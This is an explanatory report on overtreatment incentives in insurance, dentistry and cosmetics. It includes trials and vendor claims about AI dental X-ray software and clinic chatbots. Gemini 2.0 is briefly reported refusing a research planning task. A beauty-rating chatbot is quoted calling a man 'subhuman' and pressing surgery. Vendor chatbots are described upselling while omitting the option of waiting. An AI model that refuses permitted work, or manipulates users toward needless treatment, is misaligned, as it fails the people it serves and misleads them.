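When the researchers later asked 15 repair shops why insured customers paid more, most chose the explanation that such customers care less about cost. A roofer who learns that the home insurer will pay for storm damage has a similar opportunity to overcharge, but the evidence on home repair is much thinner. Gottschalk and colleagues listed four earlier field experiments on credence goods, which covered car repairs, computer repairs and taxi rides, but not damp, roofing or heating. Home repairs would be awkward to test in this way. A researcher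 can carry one computer to dozens of shops, but dozens of roofers would have to visit the same house, and independent surveyors would first have to establish what was wrong with it. The results from cars and computers show that repairers can behave this way, but not how often plumbers or roofers do.

### Life insurance agents in India

Financial advice involves no broken part to examine, so researchers need another way to show that a product is unnecessary. In *Understanding the Advice of Commissions-Motivated Agents*, Anagol, Cole and Sarkar (2013) used arithmetic. Term life insurance pays out only if the customer dies within a set period. Whole life and endowment policies combine insurance with savings, cost far more and earn the agent much more commission.

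One popular endowment policy cost a 35-year-old man about 25,200 rupees a year for 16 years and covered him for 25 years. Term insurance with the same initial cover cost about 2,800 rupees a year. If he bought the term insurance and put the difference into government savings certificates paying 8%, his family would receive more whenever he died, and he would have 50% more money if he survived. A customer who wants protection and has somewhere else to save therefore does not need the endowment policy. Some people may want it because it forces them to save, so the researchers' test customers said they wanted to cover the risk to their families at an affordable cost.

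IFMR LEAD, an Indian research organisation, reports 594 undercover meetings with insurance agents in Chennai and 229 in Ahmedabad. Among customers for whom term insurance was the suitable product, only 5% were advised to buy it alone, and 74% were advised to buy only whole life insurance. Agents often told customers that premiums for term insurance would be "wasted" if they lived, an argument that would also rule out fire insurance. Some agents tried to shame or frighten customers away from term insurance, the cheaper product. One asked, "Are you planning on killing yourself?" and another said that term insurance was not for women.

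The researchers randomly varied what customers needed and what they believed. Some customers said they had heard that term insurance was a good product, and others said the same of whole life. Agents were 10 percentage points more likely to include term insurance in their advice when the customer praised it, and 12 points more likely when the customer said she needed cheap protection. Agents gave a customer's possibly mistaken belief nearly as much weight as her need. They did so even when correcting the belief would have earned them a higher commission, perhaps because contradicting a customer could put the sale at risk.

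When agents did recommend term insurance, they usually added it to a whole life policy. They also suggested spending a similar amount whichever product they recommended. When customers had asked for affordable protection and spoken well of term insurance, agents who recommended term proposed premiums of about 31,000 rupees a year for 2.3 million rupees of cover. Those who recommended whole life proposed about 28,000 rupees a year for 522,000 rupees of cover. According to the test customers, agents typically began by working out how much the customer could afford each month, even though the customer had asked how to protect her family.

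Competition and commission disclosure had limited effects. Customers who needed term insurance but believed in whole life were about 10 points more likely to hear term insurance mentioned if they said they had been talking to another agent, though again mostly as an addition to whole life. From July 2010, the Indian regulator required agents to disclose their commission on one investment-linked policy. Agents had recommended that policy in 80 to 90% of meetings before the change, and did so in 40 to 65% afterwards. They moved customers to whole life policies, whose high commissions they did not have to disclose, and recommended term insurance no more often than before.

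### Cosmetic clinics and dental implants

Undercover studies of cosmetic clinics have been smaller and less controlled. Styles (2020), in *Beauty clinic mystery shop*, reports on visits by the non-profit Consumer NZ to ten New Zealand clinics. Five recommended dermal fillers, which clinics inject to smooth lines or add volume, and five offered Botox or a similar drug. One consultant asked a woman with a nearly flawless face what bothered her most when she looked in the mirror, then recommended both treatments and mentioned injections to dissolve fat under the chin.

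These figures do not show that half the clinics overstated need. The shoppers had gone to businesses that sell cosmetic treatment, and "fillers would soften those lines" is a fair answer to someone who dislikes her lines. No independent doctor had examined the shoppers first, and it would be hard to say what such a doctor should look for. The wording of the advice is more informative. One consultant said, "To get rid of this, it has to be plastic surgery", which may be true for a customer who wants to get rid of it. Another recommended a little Botox "just to stop those lines [getting] deeper", which gave even a customer with no complaint about her face a reason to start now.

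The evidence on risks is better, because it is fairly clear what the clinics should have told every customer. Only one clinic mentioned that fillers can in rare cases cause blindness, and none fully explained the side effects of Botox. Two offered treatment on the spot. A customer who hears about the benefits of treatment but little about its dangers will find it harder to see reasons to do nothing.

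The stakes are higher with dental implants because a dentist cannot put back the teeth removed to make room for them. KFF Health News' *Dentists Are Pulling ‘Healthy’ and Treatable Teeth To Profit From Implants*, an investigation with CBS News, draws on interviews, lawsuits and an analysis of clinics' websites. Ten experts said they had each given second opinions to several patients whose dentists had recommended a full set of implants that the experts considered unnecessary. William Giannobile, dean of Harvard's dental school, said he had seen dozens of people who had been advised to get implants they did not need. Tim Kosinski, a dentist who has placed more than 19,000 implants, said he saw as many as five people a month who had been told they needed a full set.

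Some patients said they got a sales pitch before an examination. Becky Carroll, who is suing the dental chain ClearChoice, paid $31,000 to have all her upper teeth replaced. Her own dentist had offered to repair most of her teeth with root canals and crowns. At ClearChoice, she said, she first met a "patient education consultant", and no dentist looked in her mouth until she had agreed to a loan and passed a credit check. A lawyer who has represented at least six people suing the company said all of them had started with a salesperson.

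ClearChoice has denied Carroll's claims of malpractice and negligence. In two other lawsuits, patients said the company had removed healthy teeth or teeth that did not need to come out. ClearChoice denied wrongdoing and settled both privately. The company called full sets of implants "a well-accepted standard of care" for patients with severe tooth loss or teeth unlikely to last. ClearChoice and its parent company, Aspen Dental, say that dentists make all clinical decisions and that the private equity firms that own them have no control over treatment recommendations. Two other implant experts told KFF Health News that they were not worried about private equity ownership. One of them, a clinical officer at the rival chain Affordable Care, said she had felt more pressure from patients who had been told elsewhere that their teeth had to come out, when perhaps not all of them did.

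These accounts show that unnecessary recommendations occur, but not how often. The experts saw patients who had doubts, since those happy with their implants had no reason to consult them. Some people also prefer one operation to years of repairs. Carroll said this was part of the appeal for her, and that she should have asked whether her teeth could be saved.

### Telling dishonesty from honest disagreement

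A dentist who recommends an unnecessary filling may be lying, may have misread the X-ray, or may sincerely believe in drilling early decay. The patient loses the same tooth tissue each time, but better training helps only with a misreading or a mistaken belief, and changing how dentists are paid helps mainly with lying. A sincere mistake can also come from the seller's employer. The official study guide for Indian insurance agents taught that no combination of other products could replicate whole life insurance. Anagol and colleagues added a survey of agents to the 2017 version of their study and attributed the poor advice partly to commissions and partly to limited knowledge of the products.

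Second opinions are weak evidence of dishonesty, especially when the second expert knows what the first one recommended. A more informative test would give several experts the records of all a clinic's patients, including the satisfied ones, without telling them what the clinic had advised. If the experts disagreed with each other about a case, nobody could fairly call the clinic's advice fraudulent.

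Researchers can make honest disagreement less likely by choosing a case on which experts already agree. Gottschalk and colleagues did this, and their four dentists found the diagnosis almost effortless, but the researchers still could not rule out that errors explained part of the 28%. The result also depends on the standard the researchers choose. In a 2011 European Commission study, undercover customers made 1,200 visits to financial advisers, and the researchers judged nearly 60% of the advice unsuitable. Anagol and colleagues object that the study counted recommendations of shares and mutual funds as too risky, although under standard financial theory most people should hold some.

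Researchers can separate motive from error by changing something that affects the seller's profit but not what the customer needs. Insurance does not make a memory chip take longer to replace, so incompetence cannot explain why insured customers paid so much more on average. The dentists' treatment of the student and the bank translator is harder to interpret. An honest mistake in reading an X-ray should not depend on whether the patient wears a suit, but a dentist might sincerely prefer to fill a student's tooth now because the student seems less likely to return for check-ups.

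Lu's study of Chinese hospitals, which Gottschalk and colleagues describe, varied the doctors' profit more directly. Doctors could receive a kickback when patients bought drugs at the hospital's own pharmacy. They wrote more expensive prescriptions for insured patients than for uninsured ones, but only when they stood to receive the kickback. If they had only believed that insured patients could afford better drugs, they would probably have prescribed those drugs wherever the patient planned to buy them.

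However, this kind of comparison can't detect a seller who tells every customer that she needs the expensive product, because the seller's advice doesn't change with the customer's insurance or clothes. Detecting such a seller requires a customer whose condition is known beforehand.

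## Does AI that reads dental X-rays lead to unnecessary treatment?

The 180 dentists in Zurich judged their patient's X-ray by eye. Dental practices can now buy AI software that marks suspected disease on the image in colour, and the dentist can show the marked image to the patient. This is the best-documented case so far of a business using AI to advise its customers.

In a national survey by the American Dental Association's Health Policy Institute, 22.8% of responding dentists used AI for imaging and diagnostics, and another 25.4% planned to (*Dentists Use AI to Make Appointments More Efficient*, 2026). About 13% used AI to explain findings to patients, but fewer than 5% used it to recommend treatment. In most practices, then, it is still the dentist who tells the patient what she needs, so the question is whether the software changes that advice.

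### How a mark becomes a recommendation

Developers train the software on X-rays that people have labelled to show disease. It then draws coloured boxes or patches over areas of new X-rays that resemble the labelled ones. It typically looks for decay, tartar, loss of the bone that holds the teeth, and dark areas at the tip of a root, which can mean infection. The dentist decides how to interpret each mark.

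Decay between two teeth is often painless and invisible in a mirror, so seeing it on a screen may persuade a patient to get a needed filling she has been putting off. But a red box that the AI draws around a harmless shadow looks just as convincing, and few patients can read the X-ray themselves.

Some products also let managers compare the marks with the treatment patients later received. Garrison (2026), in *5 Pearl Practice Intelligence benefits for modern dental practices*, describes one of them on behalf of its developer, the US company Pearl. The software reads a practice's X-rays, including those up to 18 months old, and flags an "opportunity" when a condition it detects has neither a treatment plan nor an appointment. According to the product's web page, *Practice Intelligence*, managers can sort results by location and dentist, see where opportunities are "stalling", and step in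 with coaching.

The product searches for patients who have a detected condition but no treatment booked. These include patients whose dentist overlooked a deep cavity and patients whose dentist decided to watch a small patch of decay for a year. The two cases may look alike on a dashboard, and the practice earns more if both patients come back for a filling. Before such software existed, a manager who wanted to question a dentist's decision to wait would have had to go through the X-rays.

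The product page calls the flagged conditions "AI-identified needs" in one place and "potential treatment needs for clinician review" in another. The second phrase is more accurate. A mark on an X-ray is evidence about the patient's condition, but whether she needs treatment also depends on how fast the condition is changing and what would happen if she waited.

Insurers buy similar software for the opposite purpose. In its slides, Overjet, another US developer, offers insurers automated review of dental claims, and offers practices a remedy for late diagnosis and "lack of patient acceptance". NVIDIA's *Tooth Tech* mentions that Pearl also sells a tool that screens claims for fraud and waste. An insurer's software might stop a dentist from billing for an unnecessary crown. However, an insurer saves money by refusing claims, so it has a reason to understate need, and its checks don't help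 patients who pay for their own treatment.

### Finding more disease and more false alarms

Software that reads dental X-rays scores areas of an image by how much they look like disease and marks those that score above a threshold. Lowering the threshold makes the software mark fainter shadows too. Some are early decay that a busy dentist would have missed, and others are healthy tooth.

*The ADEPT study* randomly divided 23 dentists into two groups and gave them the same 24 X-rays. An expert panel had found 65 tooth surfaces with decay only in the enamel (the hard outer layer) and 241 healthy surfaces. One group worked unaided, while the other saw on-screen prompts from a program called AssistDent. The table converts the study's percentages into approximate counts for an average dentist.

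| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Decayed surfaces found, out of 65 | 29 | 49 |
| Healthy surfaces wrongly called decayed, out of 241 | 9 | 35 |
| Share of "decayed" verdicts that were right | 76% | 58% |

With the AI, the average dentist made about 20 more true findings and 26 more false ones. Over a fifth of the tooth surfaces in this test were decayed, and a larger share of findings would be false among patients with healthier teeth. If only 5% of surfaces had early decay and the dentists' error rates stayed the same, about one in five findings would be correct with AI, compared with two in five without it.

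A correct finding can also lead to unnecessary treatment. Early enamel decay, like the Zurich patient's, can often be halted or reversed with treatments such as fluoride, which is why the ADEPT researchers wanted dentists to find it. A patient benefits from the software if her dentist finds the decay and prescribes fluoride. If the dentist drills instead, the patient might have been better off with the decay undetected. But missing early decay is also a risk, because some of it becomes cavities, and the dentists working without the software missed more than half of it.

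Other programs make a different trade-off between missed decay and false alarms. *From remote screening to precision prevention* (2026) summarises a set of 20 studies in which AI systems found 44% to 86% of the decay and correctly cleared 85% to 98% of what was healthy. The trade-off can also vary within one product. The German program dentalXrai Pro has a standard and a high-sensitivity mode, and Pearl offers dental chains custom detection thresholds. A chain could use such a setting to reduce false alarms or to find more to treat.

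Landymore's *Dentists Are Using AI to Scare Patients Into Unnecessary Dental Work* quotes a promise on Pearl's website to catch "37 percent more disease". NVIDIA gives a similar figure from Pearl's FDA application, in which the software spotted 36% more problems than an average dentist. Neither figure shows how many of the extra findings required treatment.

### What developers promise dentists

The dental trade calls the share of proposed treatment that patients agree to "case acceptance", and AI developers advertise that their software raises it. *Selling Sickness or Helping Patients in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Moezzi and Hofmann, 2026) examines this marketing. Moezzi, who works at a dental clinic in Oslo, and Hofmann, a medical ethicist, collected material from four companies' websites, social media accounts and press releases in September and October 2025. They looked for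 recurring themes in the words and pictures, then judged those themes by the standards of medical ethics.

| Company | What it advertised to dentists |
|---|---|
| Pearl | Case acceptance up 37% for deep cleaning below the gums, 34% for crowns and 19% for fillings; "Guaranteed ROI" |
| Overjet | 25% higher acceptance of care; an average return of 18 times the investment |
| VideaHealth | Acceptance up by more than 20%; "hidden revenue" in X-rays the practice already has |
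| Diagnocat | Faster reports, lower costs and a way to stand out from other practices |

The companies also promised benefits to patients, such as clearer explanations and earlier diagnosis. But Moezzi and Hofmann found nothing in the material about the harm that unnecessary examinations or treatment can do. They also report that Pearl said in its marketing that AI images make it "harder for patients to question" a treatment plan. They cite Pearl's home page for this phrase rather than a particular advertisement, so it is difficult to know how prominent it was.

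Higher case acceptance is good if patients have been turning down treatment they need. Suppose a dentist proposes 100 crowns, of which 80 are necessary, and patients accept half of each group. They receive 40 necessary crowns and 10 unnecessary ones. If acceptance then rises by 34%, from 50 to 67 in every 100, they receive about 54 necessary crowns and 13 unnecessary ones, so most of the additional crowns are necessary. The outcome is worse if the software also leads the dentist to propose more unnecessary crowns, but the acceptance rate would be the same.

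Doubt protects a patient only if she doubts bad advice more than good advice. If an image makes every treatment plan harder to question, it removes useful doubts along with unfounded ones. Moezzi and Hofmann accept that dentists may use AI to convince reluctant patients who need treatment. They want dentists to tell patients that the software can miss disease or mark too much, and always to mention the option of watching and waiting.

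Their study cannot show how common these sales messages are. The two researchers picked well-known companies and then chose material for its relevance, from accounts that sometimes held several hundred posts. An item could count as relevant because it mentioned case acceptance or revenue, so the sample naturally contains many such mentions. The researchers interpreted everything themselves, as their method allows, and did not measure whether other readers would have agreed. The quoted claims still show what the developers thought would persuade dentists to buy, but not what those dentists later told their patients.

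### Joanna Stern's deep cleaning

The technology journalist Joanna Stern wrote *I Am Not a Robot* about a year of using AI for as much of her life as possible. In 2026 she told the podcast *Hard Fork* about a visit to a new dentist (transcript by StationLM). The practice's Pearl software showed a lot of build-up on her teeth, and the dentist recommended a deep cleaning over four sessions. It would cost thousands of dollars, which her insurance might not cover. Stern had never needed a deep cleaning, and her teeth weren't bothering her. She recalled being told that some measurements also supported the treatment.

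Stern consulted other dentists, who advised against the deep cleaning. She said on The Jordan Harbinger Show that one of them had the same software. He agreed that it showed tartar, but after taking his own measurements he thought an ordinary cleaning would be enough. Stern never had the deep cleaning, but she did get a filling for a bad cavity that the software had also shown.

Stern then spoke to dental office workers, who asked not to be named. They told her that managers were comparing the AI's findings with the treatment dentists had sold. At chains that had bought smaller practices, managers asked why a dentist had not filled every cavity the AI had found, or why a patient had not had a deep cleaning. Dentists who preferred to wait and see were told to treat at once.

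In another interview, in StationLM's *Does Anyone Want AI Wearables?* (2026), she began to say that "many" practices pressured dentists in this way, then corrected herself to "some". Her evidence is one patient's experience and an unknown number of anonymous sources. But Pearl's management software would make it easy to apply the kind of pressure they describe.

Her interviewer, Jordan Harbinger, gave a counterexample. A new dentist had also told him that he needed a deep cleaning, and he suspected a sales pitch, but a second opinion confirmed the first. After the cleaning, he discovered that there had been years of build-up on the inside of his teeth, which his previous dentist had apparently thought acceptable. AI played no part, but the previous dentist had missed a need for treatment, and Harbinger's own suspicion almost made him miss it too.

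Pearl's chief executive, Ophir Tanz, answered Stern on the company's website. In *AI in Dentistry*, Tanz (2026) points out that none of her dentists disputed that the plaque was there, and that they disagreed only about how to treat it. Stern's own account supports this. The software did not invent a problem, but her account also shows how an accurate image can support advice that other dentists consider excessive. If better brushing would have dealt with the build-up, Stern did not need the deep cleaning, however clearly the software had marked the tartar.

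Tanz also argues that dentists have always disagreed. Pearl asked 136 dentists to review 11 X-rays. They were never unanimous, and fewer than half agreed on any given condition. So the later dentists were not necessarily right just because they came later or outnumbered the first. Software may help dentists agree on what an X-ray shows, but Stern's dentists already agreed on that. They disagreed about what to do next, and that disagreement could have cost her thousands of dollars.

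Tanz also argues that patients undervalue prevention because early tooth and gum disease often causes no symptoms. He is right that a lack of pain proves little, as Harbinger found out, but the lack of symptoms also makes it hard for patients to tell when a warning is exaggerated.

Two months later Pearl's director of clinical AI, Sarah Schuhmacher, went a little further in *Dentistry's Trust Problem* (2026). She writes of Stern's claim about upselling, "That may sometimes be true", but holds dentists responsible for how they use their tools. She says she might only monitor a small area of decay in a patient who comes every six months and brushes well, but treat the same area at once in someone with extensive decay who had not visited for years. Her example shows why a dentist cannot decide what a patient needs from an X-ray alone. It also suggests that a chain should not count untreated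 findings against its dentists without asking why they left them alone. It is harder to hold the dentist alone responsible when the practice's owner has bought software to track those decisions.

### What dentists decide when they have AI

Stern's dentists differed in many ways besides their use of software, so her case cannot show what the software contributed. Trials can isolate its effect by having the same dentists read some X-rays with AI and others without it.

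DrBicuspid's *AI system improves dentists' ability to detect caries* (2021) describes a trial that Sarah Mertens and colleagues ran at the Charité hospital in Berlin. They asked 22 dentists to look for decay on 20 X-rays each, ten with the AI program dentalXrai Pro and ten without. The dentists found 81% of the decay with AI and 72% without it, and their rate of false alarms did not change significantly. The dentists also said how they would treat each patch of decay. For decay in the enamel, they chose drilling or another invasive treatment in 24% of decisions with AI, compared with 17% without it. For decay that had just reached the dentin, the softer layer below, they did so in 66% of decisions with AI, compared with 55% without it.

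The increase in how often dentists wanted to drill enamel decay is the clearest sign in any of these trials that AI can lead to unnecessary treatment, since such decay seldom needs drilling. The increase for dentin decay is harder to judge because decay at that depth is more likely to need a filling. It is also surprising, because the AI did not significantly improve the dentists' ability to find dentin decay, so better detection does not easily explain it. Perhaps a coloured mark made familiar decay look more serious.

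Mertens and colleagues warned that AI might increase overtreatment, and suggested that software should recommend treatment suited to the depth of each patch. According to Dental Tribune's *Study highlights how artificial intelligence can be used for detection of caries*, Falk Schwendicke, who headed the Charité department behind the study, had co-founded the dentalXrai project. The warning therefore ran against the interests of the software's makers, which makes it more credible.

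A later trial of an updated version of the same program had a different result. Pul, Tichy and colleagues, in *Impact of artificial intelligence assistance on diagnosing periapical radiolucencies* (2025), asked 30 dentists in Germany and Turkey to look for dark areas around the tips of roots, which may indicate an infection that needs root canal treatment. Each dentist assessed 50 X-rays of the whole mouth, about half of them with AI. The researchers checked the dentists' assessments against three-dimensional scans of the same patients. With AI, the dentists wrongly saw disease in 2.0% of healthy teeth, compared with 4.3% without it.

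With AI, the dentists also recommended root canals or other invasive treatment slightly less often (26.8% of decisions, compared with 29.0% without AI) and waiting slightly more often (23.0%, compared with 20.7%). In the study's main comparison, these differences could easily have arisen by chance (p = 0.265), but one of its more elaborate statistical models showed a significant shift towards less treatment. Schwendicke was a senior researcher on this trial as well, and this time the result favoured the product, although he and his colleagues say they worked independently of the company.

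Pul and colleagues think the two trials differ because the AI corrected opposite mistakes. Dentists looking for early decay tend to miss it, so software that prompts them leads to more findings and more drilling. On the whole-mouth X-rays, unaided dentists often saw disease in healthy teeth, and they did so less often when the software left those teeth unmarked. Whether AI encourages treatment may therefore depend on the condition, the type of X-ray and the threshold.

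AI can also mislead dentists by leaving a diseased tooth unmarked. The dentists in this trial missed more than half of the diseased teeth with or without AI, partly because the scans reveal disease that an ordinary X-ray cannot. Those with up to ten years' experience found 49% of diseased teeth with AI, up from 44% without it. But those with more than 15 years' experience found only 41% with AI, down from 51%, though this result is uncertain because there were just seven of them. If the decline is real, AI makes some experienced dentists overlook infections that they would otherwise have caught.

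None of these dentists was treating a patient or stood to earn anything from a filling, and they knew that researchers would check their answers. A dentist with a loan to repay and a manager watching the dashboard might respond differently to the same mark. A further trial, at Radboud University Medical Center in Nijmegen, was designed to compare 25 participants' treatment recommendations with and without AI. BiotechHunter's entry, *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Dentists' Decision-Making Process During Caries Detection*, lists a planned completion date of June 2026, but no results appear to be public yet.

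### Was the additional treatment necessary?

Pearl's own figures suggest that practices sell more treatment once they have its software. Garrison reports that in ten practices, the software identified an average of more than $31,000 a month in possible treatment per practice, and completed treatment rose by more than $12,000 a month. Dentistry33's *Pearl powers AI transformation across partnerships for dentists expansive practice network* reports a 44% increase in newly diagnosed procedures at another group. In a press release (Pearl, 2026), the company says that more patients accepted treatment on the same day during a pilot at Smile Brands, but does not say how many more. Smile Brands supports 600 dental locations and is now introducing the software widely.

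A company selling software has an incentive to publish its best results, and practices that buy it may already have been trying to grow. Still, the figures are plausible, and they agree with Stern's sources about the direction of the effect. They don't show whether the $12,000 was paid to treat deep cavities that the dentists had overlooked, early decay that would never have grown, or both. The difference between $31,000 and $12,000 could mean that the dentists looked at many of the marks and rightly decided to do nothing, or that patients couldn't afford fillings they needed.

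Researchers cannot tell whether treatment was necessary by following patients who accepted it, because once a tooth is filled, no one can see how the decay would have progressed. Following people whose AI-marked teeth were left untreated would be more useful. No published study seems to have done this to find out how much AI-prompted treatment was necessary. The closest project is at the University of California, San Francisco, which tells participants that the AI's predictions will not affect their treatment and that researchers may ask them to return within 24 months. If the researchers compare the predictions with what they see at the second visit, they could learn which kinds of marked spots tend to get worse, but not how dentists behave when they act on the marks.

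*AI-Assisted Dental Caries Detection with Radiography* (2026) estimates, from an economic model, that using AI to find decay in England would cost an extra £1,071 per person and add 0.38 quality-adjusted life years, where 1 equals a year in full health. That would be good value, at about £2,800 per quality-adjusted life year. But according to the analysis, the value depends on how better detection changes treatment, and Mertens and colleagues found that dentists using AI chose to drill more often.

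There is reasonably good evidence that AI can help dentists find more early decay, and vendors report that patients accept more treatment when practices use it. Nobody has measured how much of that treatment patients could safely have declined. The nearest estimate is the increase of seven in every 100 decisions about enamel decay in the Berlin trial, which used 2021 software and dentists who were not selling anything.

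## What do AI advisers in cosmetic clinics, finance and home repair tell customers?

In most dental practices, the software's marks reach the patient through a dentist. AI advisers in other trades often reach the customer directly. A chatbot can answer a clinic's messages at midnight, software can choose a saver's investments without anyone looking at her account, and an insurer can judge a roof from an aerial photograph.

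There is also less evidence on cosmetic clinics, finance and home repair than on dentistry. Researchers have tested general-purpose chatbots on photographs of faces, a US regulator has examined one automated investment service, and homeowners have complained about systems that analyze images of roofs. But nobody seems to have measured how often a business's own AI adviser overstates or misses a customer's needs in any of these trades.

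### Chatbots that answer for the clinic

LamaniChat sells cosmetic clinics in Malaysia a chatbot that answers patients on WhatsApp and the clinic's website. The clinic pays for the software and earns money when the patient books. In LamaniChat's *Handle Aesthetic Clinic Pricing Inquiries Automatically 24/7*, a sales page aimed at clinics, a patient asks what a laser treatment costs. The chatbot quotes 500 ringgit for a small area and 900 for the full face, then asks whether she wants to treat pigmentation, acne scars or "skin rejuvenation".

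The chatbot can then suggest a package of six sessions for 4,500 ringgit, a vitamin drip to go with the laser, or a holiday discount that ends on a set date. The package costs 900 ringgit less than six separate sessions, but 3,600 ringgit more than trying one session to see whether it helps. LamaniChat claims that such upselling "significantly increases the average order value per patient", but gives no figures.

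In these sample lines, the chatbot never says that the patient needs anything. It says that "most patients treating acne scars" choose the package, which is a claim about what other people buy. The bigger risk is what the chatbot leaves out. Its question lists three reasons for treatment but no option for finding out whether treatment is worthwhile. LamaniChat says the chatbot uses only the clinic's own documents, and that when patients ask for a treatment the clinic doesn't offer, it directs them to the most similar one available there. If those documents contain only treatments and prices, the chatbot can't suggest sunscreen or waiting.

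The same design could miss a medical need. A patient who asks the price of removing a dark spot may first need a doctor to check it for skin cancer. LamaniChat says that clinical questions go to a member of staff, but this patient has asked only about price.

LamaniChat also warns clinics about slow replies. A patient who writes on Friday evening and hears nothing until Monday "has had the entire weekend to second-guess the decision". The clinic may lose a sale, but because the service is elective, the patient loses nothing by thinking it over for a weekend and may save thousands of ringgit.

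Other companies sell clinics software that shows customers how they might look after treatment. EntityMed's *Fill up your cosmetic injectors' time slots with AI* describes a simulator that a clinic can link to from Instagram. Customers see the simulated result on their own face and book a consultation, while the software collects details such as the areas they want treated. Globaldev's *How AI skin analysis works in aesthetic medicine* (2026) promotes software that assesses several features of a face within seconds, and presents it as a way to give patients realistic expectations. It might do so, since a customer who sees how small the improvement would be may decide against treatment. But a simulator produces a new image only of the treated face, because declining would leave her looking as she does in the photograph she uploaded.

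These pages are all marketing. They are a good guide to what vendors think clinics want, but they provide no evidence of what the chatbots and simulators have told real patients.

### Faces as lists of faults

Software may have already given a customer a list of faults before she arrives at the clinic. The Korea Times' *AI beauty ratings raise concerns for young people* (2026) describes websites and apps that score people's attractiveness from a photo or video. Some also point out "flaws" and suggest improvements, and some run live contests in which viewers mock whoever gets the lower score.

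Skin scores work in a similar way. HiMirror, a smart mirror that Dazed describes, rates the user's skin on eight attributes, including pores, fine lines and dark spots, combines the ratings into a score from 1 to 100, and then recommends products. Every adult has pores, and most eventually have fine lines, so almost everyone will lose points on a scale that deducts for them. The company's founder called 90 a healthy score, which implies that 80 is unhealthy, even if the person's skin needs no treatment.

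Technical vocabulary can have the same effect. Input's *AI algorithm scores are only worsening our obsession with beauty*, which summarises an MIT Technology Review investigation, lists "nasolabial folds" among the features that face-analysis tools assess. These creases between the nose and the corners of the mouth deepen in nearly everyone with age. The tools then gave recommendations that included surgery. A customer who had never worried about the creases is given an anatomical term for them and a proposed solution.

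Qoves, one of the companies that Input names, sells personalised beauty advice. Its staff have since tested whether general-purpose chatbots judge faces as people do. In *Beauty is in the AI of the beholder*, Grandas, Cely-Acosta and colleagues (2026) gave four chatbots 102 photographs that 2,513 people had already rated from 1 (much less attractive than average) to 7 (much more attractive than average).

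| Rater | Average rating |
|---|---|
| People | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.3 | 4.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.7 |
| Grok 4.20 | 5.2 |

The chatbots ranked the faces much as people did. For the first three chatbots, the correlation with the average human ranking was about 0.75, higher than a typical person's 0.59. Grok's was 0.58. Grok's ratings were also inconsistent. The researchers had to average 41 of them per face to get a stable result, so a user who asks once gets a number that depends heavily on chance.

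Grandas and colleagues conclude that chatbots overrate beauty. The chatbots certainly rate faces higher than people do, but it is less clear that the human ratings are right. The average face should get a 4 on this scale, and the human raters gave these faces a point less on average. GPT-5.3's average was closer to the middle of the scale. The conclusion also suits Qoves, which competes with free chatbots for people who want an opinion on their looks. But the researchers published their study plan in advance and used photographs and ratings that anyone can check.

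A general chatbot can flatter someone's appearance and still suggest filler. The researchers asked the chatbots only for a number, so the ratings don't show whether they would recommend treatment. Human ratings fell by about 0.04 points for each year of a face's age, and the chatbots' ratings fell at a similar rate. A 45-year-old would therefore score about 0.4 points lower than an otherwise similar 35-year-old. An app that presents this drop as a problem could eventually offer treatment to every long-term customer.

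Different instructions can make a chatbot far harsher. In her newsletter, Molly White describes one for rating looks that called a man "subhuman" and laid out a plan with at least eight procedures, including jaw implants, a nose job and hair transplants. It said that without surgery he could not compete with better-looking men, and repeatedly told him that women would ignore and reject him. The chatbot exaggerated the harm of forgoing surgery and dismissed the option of doing nothing in the same reply. No clinic ran this chatbot, but a clinic could write similar instructions, presumably in politer language.

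### What low scores do to people

Dawn Branley-Bell, a psychologist at Northumbria University, has warned that beauty ratings may harm the body image of teenagers and young adults, according to The Korea Times. Her concern is reasonable, but most of the research so far is not about ratings. *When the AI Self Becomes the Ideal Self*, a systematic review, includes two surveys by Garg and colleagues of 780 people who used AI beauty filters. People used the filters more if the edited picture matched the person they wanted to be. The surveys took place at a single point in time, so they cannot show whether filters make people unhappy with their faces or whether people who are already unhappy with their faces use filters more.

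A filter also differs from a score in that it shows a smoother version of the user's face and leaves her to draw her own conclusions, whereas a score grades the face she has. The claim that such scores create demand for cosmetic treatment is plausible but untested. No published experiment seems to have randomly given people high or low AI scores and then measured how they felt about their looks or whether they booked a treatment.

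Practical Dermatology's *AI Beauty Tools May Favor Narrower Facial Aesthetic Standards* (2026) reports on a review in a surgical journal which suggests that AI systems may converge on a narrow and often Westernized ideal of beauty. The reviewers advise surgeons to consider screening for body dysmorphic disorder, a preoccupation with flaws that others barely notice, when a patient brings an AI-edited picture to show the result they want. A patient with this disorder may need psychological help rather than a procedure, so an adviser that offers only procedures would overstate one need and miss the other.

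### Treatment plans from photographs

In *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Chatbots for Facial Injection Planning*, Radulesco, Ebode and colleagues (2025) asked six chatbots to plan treatment for 40 patients who had come to a hospital in Marseille for facial injections. They gave the chatbots photographs of each patient and the patient's request. The chatbots had to choose botulinum toxin (the drug in Botox), a hyaluronic acid filler or both, and specify where to inject and how much. Two specialists scored the plans from −10 to +10.

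OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o scored best, averaging about 7.9, followed by Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 6.3, Copilot Pro at 4.1 and Llama 3.3 at −1.9. Google's Gemini 2.0 refused the task, replying that it required medical expertise. These are all 2024 models, and current ones may behave differently.

GPT-4o occasionally proposed injections in areas the patient had not asked about. The researchers thought these suggestions rested on a good understanding of anatomy. For example, it paired treatment of the creases beside the nose with injections in the cheeks, for a more natural result. Copilot also added areas, but without a clear reason. The patient may find these two kinds of suggestion hard to tell apart, since both add treatment she had not asked about.

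The chatbots also disagreed about quantities. For the lips, Llama proposed an average of 2.6 millilitres of filler, while the others proposed between 0.9 and 1.5. For the lines beside the eyes, Llama proposed 36 units of botulinum toxin, more than twice as much as o1, GPT-4o or Claude. A clinic that followed Llama's plans would sell more product and risk overfilling customers' faces. Claude's doses, by contrast, were often too low. GPT-4o did not treat an autoimmune disease as a reason to avoid filler, and Claude raised an alert about it but still included the injection.

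This experiment could not measure how often a chatbot would advise against treatment. Every patient wanted injections, and none of the five scoring criteria covered whether treatment was worthwhile. The prompt asked the chatbot to choose among products, so a reply that treatment would make little difference would not have followed the instructions.

Other evaluations can more directly penalise an AI adviser for recommending less. *Comparative Performance of Current Patient-Accessible Artificial Intelligence Large Language Models* compared ChatGPT with Google's chatbot, then called Bard. For a woman who disliked her loose skin and wrinkles, Bard suggested a facelift, a brow lift, eyelid surgery, fillers or laser treatment. Both chatbots told her to consult a plastic surgeon. The researchers faulted Bard for leaving out neck lifts, fat grafting, peels and several other procedures, and preferred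 ChatGPT's longer list. This is a fair test if the patient has already decided to have something done, but training models to do well on it would teach them to list more procedures.

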